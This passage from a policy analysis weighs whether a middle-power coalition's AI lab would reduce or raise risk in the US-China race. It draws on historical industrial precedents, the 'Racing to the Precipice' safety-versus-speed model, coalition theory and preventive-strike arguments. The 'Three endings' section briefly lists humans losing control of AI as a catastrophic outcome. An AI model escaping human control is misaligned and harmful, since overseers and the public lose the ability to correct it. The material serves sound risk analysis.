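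A third actor can fail at first and still succeed later, as Europe did with rockets. In the 1960s several European countries each built part of a joint rocket, and engineers discovered late that the French and German stages did not fit together. The European Space Agency, which followed, gave one country the lead on each major project and let the others decide how much to contribute. By mid-1986 its Ariane rocket had won half the market for commercial satellite launches.

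### Urenco's cheaper method

Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the isotope that splits easily. Until 1970, enrichment was mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to Laka's *Urenco 1970‒2020* (2020), a critical history from an anti-nuclear archive. In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, and in 1971 they founded Urenco to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges.

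American plants enriched uranium by pushing uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which took enormous amounts of electricity. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones and need only a small fraction of the power. It could therefore compete without building a bigger version of the American plants.

Urenco was also lucky that in 1974 the US government stopped taking new enrichment orders, because it had already sold the capacity of its plants, and customers had to look elsewhere. Some of the market went to Eurodif, a French-led competitor, and to Soviet exports. Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes steady growth in Urenco's capacity and market share after that. The company claimed a 29 percent share of the world market in 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Urenco Group*.

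The United States eventually became a customer of Urenco and the host of one of its plants. PolicyRisk lists that plant, in New Mexico, as the country's only commercial uranium enrichment plant, and a 2024 ban on imports of Russian enriched uranium made American utilities more dependent on it.

The partnership has lasted more than 50 years. According to Urenco, the British and Dutch states each still own a third, and two German utilities own the rest. Joint ownership under a treaty seems to have worked much better than Unidata's committees, perhaps because none of the three countries had a commercial centrifuge plant of its own to fall back on.

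Urenco also did serious, unintended harm to international security. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

### How buyers created a market for GSM

GSM, the standard behind most of the world's second-generation mobile phones, did not have to displace a dominant product. *The Road To GSM* (Haug, 2007) describes Europe in 1982 as a very fragmented market of national monopolies. According to *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007), most operators belonged to governments and protected their country's equipment makers. Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a joint group to design one system for all of Europe.

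The plan nearly failed five years later. France and Germany were tempted by a different radio technology, and a meeting in early 1987 ended without agreement. Stephen Temple, a British official, arranged a call between the British and German ministers, and a meeting in Bonn then rescued the proposal. According to Cambridge Wireless's account of a talk by Temple, at least three countries had to launch together to give handset makers a large enough market to bring costs down.

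On 7 September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising to use the common standard for their next networks and to open those networks in 1991. Ericsson's *All agreed* credits the first promise with creating a market that manufacturers could plan for, and the second with giving the project momentum. According to Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007), the operators ordered equipment in 1988, and the first commercial networks were running by 1992.

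By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the GSM agreement. Japan never adopted GSM, and the United States chose a different standard in 1993, but GSM broke into the American market between 1997 and 1999, according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*. According to the GSMA, GSM later reached over 90 percent of the global market.

A few state-owned buyers committed themselves before the product existed, and industry then built it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to create demand for European AI. But the EU's gigafactory tender guarantees much less demand, because public purchases would cover only a fraction of the cost and bidders doubt that private customers will cover the rest. Today's buyers of AI are also mostly private companies, and ministers cannot commit them to a purchase.

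### Marconi's refusal to connect

In the early 1900s the Marconi company was the leading operator of radio at sea. It barred its stations from exchanging messages with ships and stations that used another company's equipment, so shipowners had a strong reason to choose Marconi. Like SpaceX with Starlink, Marconi was a private company that decided who could use a vital network.

The company was British and also had close ties to Italy. Germany feared that Britain, which already dominated the seas and undersea telegraph cables, would also control radio. An introduction to North American Review's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations* (1903) explains that Germany saw this as a military threat. Germany supported a competing system, which became the company Telefunken in 1903, and invited other governments to Berlin to write common rules.

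At the 1903 conference, the German delegate accused Marconi of trying to force one system on the whole world, according to the ITU. Britain and Italy led the opposition, but Germany, Austria, Hungary, Spain, the United States, France and Russia signed a draft. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reprints it. The governments met again three years later, and this time Britain and Italy joined in. The American ambassador's report, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), lists 26 countries.

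ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* notes that an additional agreement required ships to communicate with one another whatever system they used. Even Marconi's own journal, *Marconi Review* (1928), later called the end of the company's old policy against communicating with rival systems perhaps the conference's most striking decision.

Governments gave up almost nothing by adopting the rule, and they could enforce it. A coastal station is easy to find, and since 1904 Marconi had needed a licence to operate one in Britain. A captain whose call went unanswered could complain. Compliance with a limit on AI training is much harder to observe. Marconi also kept its business after 1906 and only had to stop excluding others, while the AI treaties that middle powers and MIRI propose would stop the leading developers from building what they most want to build.

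Marconi affected great-power relations, but the effect was probably the opposite of what it wanted. Its refusal to connect with rival systems gave Germany a reason to support a competitor and other states a reason to agree on rules. The wider rivalry between Britain and Germany continued.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

The 1982 pipeline dispute is the best precedent for what Europe might do if Washington tried to control its technology exports. West European companies had agreed to supply machinery and steel pipe for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, values the equipment at $15 billion. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from selling energy equipment to the Soviet Union.

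The ban alone did not stop the European companies. In June 1982 Reagan extended it to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to any foreign company that used American technology under licence. Bruegel counts more than 20 affected companies in West Germany, France, Italy and Britain. The order required some of them to break contracts that had been legal when they signed them.

Washington had targeted a real chokepoint. The pipeline's compressors used turbines based on General Electric designs, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that only one European licensee, France's Alsthom, could make its own rotors.

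The four governments told their companies to carry on. A British minister even forbade firms to comply with the American embargo (Hansard, 1982). In August the freighter Borodine left Le Havre with three compressors, and Washington immediately banned exports of American goods and technology to the two companies responsible (Papers Past, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.*). On 9 September six turbines made by the British company John Brown left Glasgow. General Electric had already supplied their rotors and blades (Christian Science Monitor, *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR*, 1982).

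American officials then hesitated. One said the full penalty could destroy John Brown, "and the British are good allies", according to Papers Past. American companies also opposed the sanctions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to lift them. Reagan lifted them in November, about five months after extending them, and said the allies had agreed to tighten other controls on trade with the Soviet Union. Gas began to flow in 1984.

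Four governments resisted Washington together without a treaty, a common fund or any penalty for leaving. They could do this partly because each had its own contracts, jobs and gas supply to protect. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* found them deeply angry about the American claim to control companies on their soil, and looking for ways around it. An embargo on lithography machines would be harder to sustain because members would have to give up sales for the sake of the group.

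The dispute over the MATCH Act resembles 1982 more closely, since the Netherlands and Japan would also be defending sales their companies already make. The main difference is that John Brown already had the American parts for the turbines it shipped, whereas ASML needs a continuing supply of light sources from San Diego. Washington could therefore punish Dutch defiance much more easily.

### Japanese memory chips

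In 1978, American companies had 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. By 1986 they had 20 percent, and Japanese companies' share had grown from under 30 percent to 75 percent. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, attributes Japan's rise to demand from its consumer electronics industry. The big Japanese chipmakers also made televisions and other electronics, so they were their own customers. Most of their American competitors were smaller companies that sold only chips.

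US chipmakers asked Washington for help, and the US and Japan reached an agreement in 1986. Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to help foreign companies win 20 percent of its chip market within five years. In March 1987 Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because his administration believed Japan had broken the agreement. It was the first retaliation of that size against Japan since the Second World War.

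The agreement helped Japanese chipmakers in one respect, by raising prices for a product they dominated. Prices soared in 1988, and American computer makers had to pay them. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to oppose the agreement, and the 1991 version dropped the rules on selling below cost. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992.

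In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that Japan could upset the military balance of the Cold War by selling chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan never tried this, and had good reason not to, since it relied on the United States for its defence and much of its export income. Forethought now proposes a similar threat, with China as the alternative buyer.

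Japan's lead in memory chips did not last. The Shashi's *Semiconductors*, a history of Japanese companies, attributes the decline to the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement and the rise of South Korea's Samsung. Japan's last big DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012. South Korea had taken the same opportunity as Japan, and its companies now make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

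### Winning a market without changing a rivalry

Most successful challengers won a place in a market but had little influence on the great-power rivalry of their time.

| Case | Starting position | Time and money | Dominant side's response | Change in the market | Change in the great-power rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | American makers had over 80% of Western jet deliveries | 9 years from first talks to first service; $15–22 billion in launch aid | Trade cases and tariffs | Now delivers more aircraft than Boeing | None |
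| Unidata | IBM dominated; the partners had 9% of Europe | Dissolved after 2½ years; cost unclear | None needed | None | None |
| Urenco | Mainly an American and Soviet monopoly | About 40 years to reach 29%; cost unclear | Washington ran short of capacity, then hosted a Urenco plant | Ended Western dependence on American enrichment | Small, apart from the leak to Pakistan |
| GSM | No common European network | 10 years; operators paid for their own networks | The United States chose another standard | Over 90% of the market | None |
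| Marconi | Led marine radio and refused rivals' messages | 3 years of talks; little public money | Britain objected, then signed | Rival systems had to connect | New rules, but the rivalry continued |
| Soviet pipeline | Turbines depended on American designs | 5 months; some firms lost American supplies | Penalties, then retreat | European firms kept their contracts | The Soviet Union earned more from gas |
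| Japanese memory | American makers had 70% of DRAM | 8 years to reach 75%; mostly company money | Trade agreement and 100% tariffs | Japan led, then lost to South Korea | None; an ally replaced American suppliers |

The pipeline case comes closest to shifting the balance between two rivals, because Europe's equipment and its purchases of gas brought the Soviet Union money that the United States wanted to deny it. The Soviet Union still collapsed within a decade. Europe's main gain was that the United States had to accept a limit on what it could order its allies to do.

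Apart from Marconi, these challengers came from countries allied with the United States during the Cold War. Washington disliked losing sales to them, but it wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union and rarely tried to ruin their companies. The official who worried about destroying John Brown stated this reasoning explicitly. Washington would show an AI coalition the same restraint if it saw the coalition as a commercial nuisance, but probably not if it saw a competitor in developing superintelligence. The June 2026 order, which treated Britain and France the same as China, suggests that this restraint has weakened.

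Arguably, though, market success is sometimes all a country needs. Europeans who wanted their own aircraft industry got one, and it did not matter to them that the Cold War continued as before. A coalition that only wanted reliable AI for its hospitals could likewise be satisfied without changing the US-China rivalry. But whatever it called its project, it would then have joined the camp that wants middle powers to adapt to the rivalry.

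### How far these cases apply to AI

#### Speed

Works in Progress argues that governments are generally better at supporting companies in established markets, where innovation is slow and incremental. Airbus had that advantage, since its A320 entered service in 1988 to replace aircraft that had been flying for more than two decades. A frontier AI model stays at the frontier for perhaps three months. At that rate, the leading model would change about 36 times in the nine years Airbus needed to put its first aircraft into service.

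Memory chips are the main evidence against this argument. From 1970 to 1985, a new generation of DRAM with four times the capacity arrived every three years, and Japan still took the lead. Irwin explains that a company unprepared for the next generation could lose its sales within months, so each generation put the leaders at risk and gave newcomers another chance to enter. Japanese companies made their first gains with one generation and took about two-thirds of the market for the next.

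Japan's chipmakers showed that a fast-moving market doesn't always protect whoever is ahead, but they were large, quick companies with factories, cash and a huge home market. China's AI developers resemble them much more than a coalition of governments does. Europe's institutions have a record of moving slowly. The European Commission proposed a computing research programme in 1976, and governments didn't approve it until 1979, after cutting its budget by more than three-quarters.

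A late start could also be far harder to overcome in AI than it was in aircraft, because AI systems may automate some of the research needed to build their successors, whereas an existing Airbus does little to help engineers design the next one.

#### Reliance on the rival's parts

Airbus shows that a challenger can start with its rival's components and reduce its dependence later. American parts fell from as much as 40 percent of the cost of the early models to about 8 percent of the A320. Some dependence remains, and Airbus still reports significant shortages of engines from the American company Pratt & Whitney.

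A coalition lab could hope for a similar path, with Nvidia in the role of the American engine makers, but it would start from a much weaker position. Chips and data centres take up more than half of Leicht's budget, and no European company makes a processor comparable to Nvidia's, whereas Rolls-Royce made engines. A frontier lab would also need new American chips every few years, while an airline can fly an aircraft for decades once it has the engines. Washington could refuse any of the lab's chip orders.

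Unlike in the early days of Airbus, dependence in AI is mutual, which might deter a ban on chip sales. But the supplying countries would have to act together, as Europe has done only when its existing business was at stake.

#### A fixed or moving target

The clearest successes involved a target that did not change. The enrichment level that reactor fuel needs did not rise each year as Urenco improved. The GSM group settled the basic parameters in 1987, so manufacturers could work towards them. Marconi had to achieve a result that any radio operator could recognise, and the pipeline needed a fixed number of turbines.

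Memory chips changed quickly but predictably. Everyone knew the next generation would hold four times as much data, and chips from different companies were almost interchangeable. AI is less predictable than memory chips were, but more predictable than it was ten years ago, because developers can expect more compute to produce better models. Customers can also switch between AI models within days. Mainframe customers had to adapt all their programs to a new machine, which helped IBM keep them. A company with a good new AI model would therefore win customers more easily than Unidata could have with a good computer.

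The joint projects that aimed at a fast-moving leader did worst. France and Germany launched Quaero in 2005 to compete with Google's search engine. The partners split along national lines and kept changing the project's goals, and it ended in 2013. Quaero had both weak management and a fast-moving competitor, so it's unclear which caused it to fail.

Airbus is therefore a better precedent for some AI projects than for others. Helping a hospital summarise patient records is close to a fixed target, and steady public investment could produce a good model for it. Tan and colleagues' plan for a company that starts with existing open models fits the history fairly well. Matching the best American labs is very different from building a better medium-range airliner, and Leicht's plan has no close precedent among these cases.

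ICL faced the same choice in computing. In 1979 IBM announced a new range that offered the same performance for a quarter to a third of the old price, and ICL began to develop faster chips to keep up. Its new chief executive, Robb Wilmot, cancelled part of that effort in 1981, saying "Even if we become competitive, we will only be competitive for a microsecond." ICL bought its chip technology from the Japanese company Fujitsu instead, and its mainframes became very profitable. In 1990 Fujitsu bought control of ICL.

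## Whether a third competitor would calm or worsen the race

A coalition could build a competitive AI model and still make the race more dangerous. Its members would depend less on Washington, but the extra competition might lead every developer to test its models less, and a frightened government would have one more lab to worry about. Evidence that an outsider can influence the race is therefore not evidence that it would lower the chance of a war or an AI disaster.

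### How competition erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

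The danger also depends on µ and on enmity, e. When µ is large, skill varies so much that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a hostile race with µ = 1 and e = 1, suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But if it wins, its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. With two teams, it wins half the time, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 1/2. The gain and the harm are equal at s = 1/2, which makes the chance of a disaster 50 percent.

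With three teams, each wins only a third of the time, so each expects to suffer from its own recklessness less often. The equilibrium safety level falls to s = 1/3, and the chance of a disaster rises to 67 percent. For n teams, the risk in this version is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks:

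| What each team knows | Hostile race (e = 1, µ = 1), two teams | Three teams | Milder race where skill matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 3), two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 15.7% | 22.3% |

Of these cases, a third team lowers the risk only when teams know just their own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The benefit is small, and at this level of enmity it appears only when µ is above about 2.7. A fourth team would push the risk back up to 9.6 percent. AI developers today know a good deal about each other's capabilities from public tests, although they hide their unreleased models. That puts the real race closer to the bottom row, where a third team raises the risk.

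However, the real race already has more than two teams. If five American and two Chinese labs are competing at the frontier, a coalition's lab would be the eighth. In the hostile race where no team has any information, a third team adds 17 percentage points of risk, but an eighth adds less than two.

The risk in that version depends on the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A third team would not raise the risk if its arrival somehow reduced everyone's enmity by a third. An outsider that calmed the two rivals without competing would lower the risk. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 cuts it from 50 to 33 percent.

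### What the model leaves out

Every team in the model is equally likely to be the most capable, whereas a coalition's lab would start far behind OpenAI or Anthropic. Every team also dislikes every other equally, though European governments would presumably mind an American success less than a Chinese one. The model's race has a single winner, and no one has time to spy, sign a treaty or attack. Losing teams in the model do no damage, but a real lab in second place could still release a dangerous model.

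*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simple race where unsafe development was faster. Players were more likely to choose it after falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Their general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their later choices once the analysis controlled for these two factors. The finding is exploratory, and the players had no real lab or country at stake. But it suggests that a lab entering the race late would be tempted to cut corners on safety, and that the leaders might do the same in response.

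*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in a similar game, in groups of two to five. A safe move advanced a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The leader won a prize of 100, but its risk of losing everything rose with its share of unsafe moves. Adding players had no consistent effect, because the models responded differently. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so the results are a poor guide to what governments would do.

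### Theories of three-sided contests

Georg Simmel's *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, published in English in 1902, describes two ways a third party can help settle a conflict. A mediator passes each side's claims to the other without the anger, which works only if both sides already have good reasons to make peace. An arbitrator decides the dispute, so both sides must trust the arbitrator's judgement in advance. Simmel thinks disputing parties do best with someone who has no stake in the outcome, and mentions medieval Italian cities that brought in judges from elsewhere. By that test, Britain would be an awkward mediator between Washington and Beijing, since it helped found Pax Silica.

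Simmel also describes the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who benefits from other people's quarrel. This third party can be very weak if the two rivals are almost equal, as when a tiny political party decides which of two large ones will govern. The United States and China are far from equal in compute. Even if China added the chips of every other country except the United States to its own, it would have only 28 percent of the total, by Epoch AI's newest count. A third country can still benefit when both sides court it, as Kazakhstan has, but it then has little reason to help end the rivalry.

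In the 1950s, the American sociologist Theodore Caplow asked which two members of a group of three would combine against the third. He assumed that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) put the theory in mathematical form. If the strongest member is weaker than the other two together, the weakest can become a valuable partner. If the strongest is stronger than both together, Caplow expects no coalition, because an alliance would not change who controls whom.

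The United States has more AI chips than the other two competitors combined, so Caplow's theory predicts that they won't form a coalition against it. A coalition looks more capable of outweighing the United States if power is measured by control of supply chokepoints, because American companies can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The theory also treats coalitions as lasting, although real ones can dissolve as soon as a member gets what it wanted.

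*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) gives the political scientist Randall Schweller's example of three great powers with strengths of 9, 6 and 3. When two of them defeat the third, they divide its strength roughly in proportion to their own. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the middle power, the strongest ends up with 13 and the weakest with 5. If it helps the middle power defeat the strongest, the middle power ends up with 12 and the weakest with 6. The weakest does better in the second case, so the two weaker powers should ally.

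Applied to AI, this predicts that a strong coalition of middle powers would lean towards China. But in 2026 the European Union leaned the other way by joining Pax Silica, even during the American order against Fable 5. Europe relies on American military protection, and Motin counts only the United States, China and Russia as great powers. The prediction might become more relevant if the coalition could defend itself.

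Motin also finds three-power systems unusually violent. Three historical examples, from the eastern Mediterranean and China between the third century BC and the sixth century AD, had nine major wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Systems with two great powers had one every 35 years, and those with more than three had one every 39. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars. If a similar pattern held for AI, the danger would come more from China's reaction than from the newcomer.

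Nine ancient wars, all fought long before nuclear weapons, are thin evidence for that conclusion. R. Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, reached the opposite one, reasoning that the third power will always help the victim of an attack because letting the attacker grow would endanger it. Motin's argument about arms control is easier to accept. Three powers have three relationships to manage instead of one, and each must worry that an agreement with one rival leaves it exposed to the other.

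### Three endings and the vassal's wager

The theories so far say little about how fast AI might change the balance of power. In AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), researchers consider what happens if AI takes over the main work of AI research. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous development, and that whoever has the best AI researcher soon leads in every other important capability. The superpowers then race to superintelligence, and the race ends in one of three ways:

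- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
- A superpower that is losing attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.
- Humans lose control of the AI, with consequences as bad as extinction.

Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding supplies, but the researchers expect the superpowers to develop domestic replacements within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if AI development passed a certain point. That threat might not deter anyone, because nobody could define the point exactly and the threat would allow no smaller response.

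The remaining option is the vassal's wager of allying with one superpower. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war on the way, and then respect an ally that could no longer resist. To use invented numbers, if each step had an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would succeed only about 41 percent of the time, so a bet that looks good at each step can be poor overall.

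The bleak conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. AI Scenarios assumes there are no effective international agreements, so its model can't show that they would fail. The researchers are much less sure what would happen if AI progress levelled off. In that case they worry about new weapons, large-scale manipulation and foreign AI companies automating much of a middle power's economy. A coalition's own models might be quite useful against at least the last of these.

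### Whether a lead could be decisive

Many experts doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks nuclear deterrence would survive. A country with very advanced AI would still have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept every missile, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network.

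A lead might not last either. Rendall and colleagues mention the argument that spies could quickly erase it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a country would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities jumped very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders, which fits this view, but they have done so while humans still did most of the research.

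These doubts are strongest for nuclear weapons, where the attacker could lose a city through a single failure. They offer less reassurance about how governments would behave. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, but point out that a rival might attack because it believed one was. A third competitor could therefore make war more likely by alarming its rivals, even if its models never justified the alarm.

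### Why a government might attack first

The case for expecting such attacks comes mainly from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a country facing a rival's monopoly on superintelligence may turn to preventive action, such as cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker:

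| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China sabotages or attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. The same numbers give about a 17 percent chance of the more frightening case, in which China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

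The second claim is probably the most contestable. China could hardly trust an American promise to leave it alone, since nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had overwhelming power. But Chinese leaders would fear retaliation, and AI improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to strike. Delaney expects any attacks to begin with hacking and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before any missile strikes.

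A capable third lab could make the first claim less likely to be true. In this argument, China fears that the United States alone will have superintelligence, and a lab in a third country would prevent that. But the lab would reassure Beijing only if it were truly independent. If Beijing expected the coalition to side with Washington in a crisis, it would see the new lab as an extension of the American programme.

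### How another lab could add to the danger

Adding a third lab would raise the number of possible attacks from two to six, because each lab would face two rivals instead of one. The newcomer might be the most tempting target, because striking a lab in Canada or Germany could seem less risky than striking one in Texas. Most members of a coalition have no nuclear weapons, so they would depend for protection on France or Britain, if those countries were members, or on the United States, whose lab they were trying to match.

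Sabotage would also become harder to trace, because an American lab hit by a cyberattack would have two obvious suspects instead of one. Karl Mueller, in another essay from the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that threats of retaliation work poorly when a victim can't tell who attacked. Delaney points out that Russia, another possible attacker, may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects because it can't compete with them.

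Countries can create new targets for attack without building a lab, as the Gulf states are doing by hosting American data centres. An attack there might be less likely to start a nuclear war than one on American soil, so a rival might risk it. Forethought mentions the idea of the United States deliberately placing data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, so that allies could destroy them if it broke a deal over access. That might make the American promise more believable, but enemies could destroy the data centres too.

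A multinational lab would also have more people and sites to protect from spies. The theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs shows how much damage a single leak can do. A stolen AI model would reduce one danger, because it would narrow the leader's advantage and so weaken the case for attacking the leader. But Fearon considers the main danger to be that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, and every additional copy increases that danger.

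### How outsiders could calm the race

Outsiders have the most to offer if the rivals would like to stop racing but don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather race whatever the other does. They think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner risks war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a formal model in which, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a superpower's own interests.

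Verification could then be enough, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* suggests that a third country might do it. Neither superpower would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities makes teams less careful, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. This suggests that an inspector should report whether each side is keeping its promises but reveal as little as possible about how good its models are. That would be difficult, since inspectors might need to examine training runs closely enough to learn both.

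Experts also disagree about whether anyone could tell a forbidden project from an ordinary one. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth at present, because the leading companies train their best models to sell them.

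One proposed solution is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, rather than to limit AI itself. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since governments could pay them more for compliant systems and keep others out of valuable markets. Suppliers such as the Netherlands or South Korea might fit into such a group. However, labelling military systems wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence for civilian customers.

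A broker also needs to know what each side wants. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* finds that neither superpower has clearly stated what winning would mean, largely because officials within each disagree. Britain or Singapore could help the two governments compare their fears, but couldn't settle the disagreements within each government.

Guarantees from outsiders also have a time limit. Patell and Guest explain that countries usually keep promises partly because others can punish them later for breaking them. Nobody could punish a country with a decisive lead, so a broker would have to secure limits on development before any country gained one.

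Simmel notes that a common enemy can unite a group, so a third competitor might calm the race between the two leaders. If the United States and China both feared a coalition's lab, they might agree to control all such projects. But a third lab would make an agreement between only the two of them less useful. MIRI thinks a pause by the two might last a couple of years, but a coalition lab already near the frontier could shorten it to months unless it joined.

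A third actor with its own frontier programme would have to join negotiations in which each side needs to trust two others. If each party independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, a government could be 90 percent confident in an agreement with one rival but only 81 percent confident in an agreement with two. So the actor best placed to verify a pause is probably one with strong technical skills and no frontier programme of its own. This makes brokering an alternative to building a joint lab rather than a step that follows it.

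### Crisis exercises

Role-playing games that simulate an AI race can test some of these arguments, but only loosely. In one, Intelligence Rising, players represent four or more governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent. They make research and policy decisions as AI advances and face the crises that follow. International agreements, and the difficulty of keeping them, are recurring themes in these games.

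The game is also meant to make decision-makers more aware of catastrophic risks, so its scenarios contain the dangers its designers already worry about. Because it always has at least four sides, it also can't show what happens when a third competitor joins a race between two.

Canada has studied the problem as a country outside the race. Its Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, worked with a Canadian think tank on CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The report explores a range of possible AI futures and their implications for national and global security, and it recommends that governments act immediately. Such scenarios can help a government prepare, but they don't show whether Washington or Beijing would listen to that government in a crisis.

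A more informative exercise would run the same crisis many times with a third lab, without one, and with a neutral inspector instead. Experienced officials would need to play the American and Chinese leaders, since much of the danger comes from how those governments interpret the newcomer's actions.
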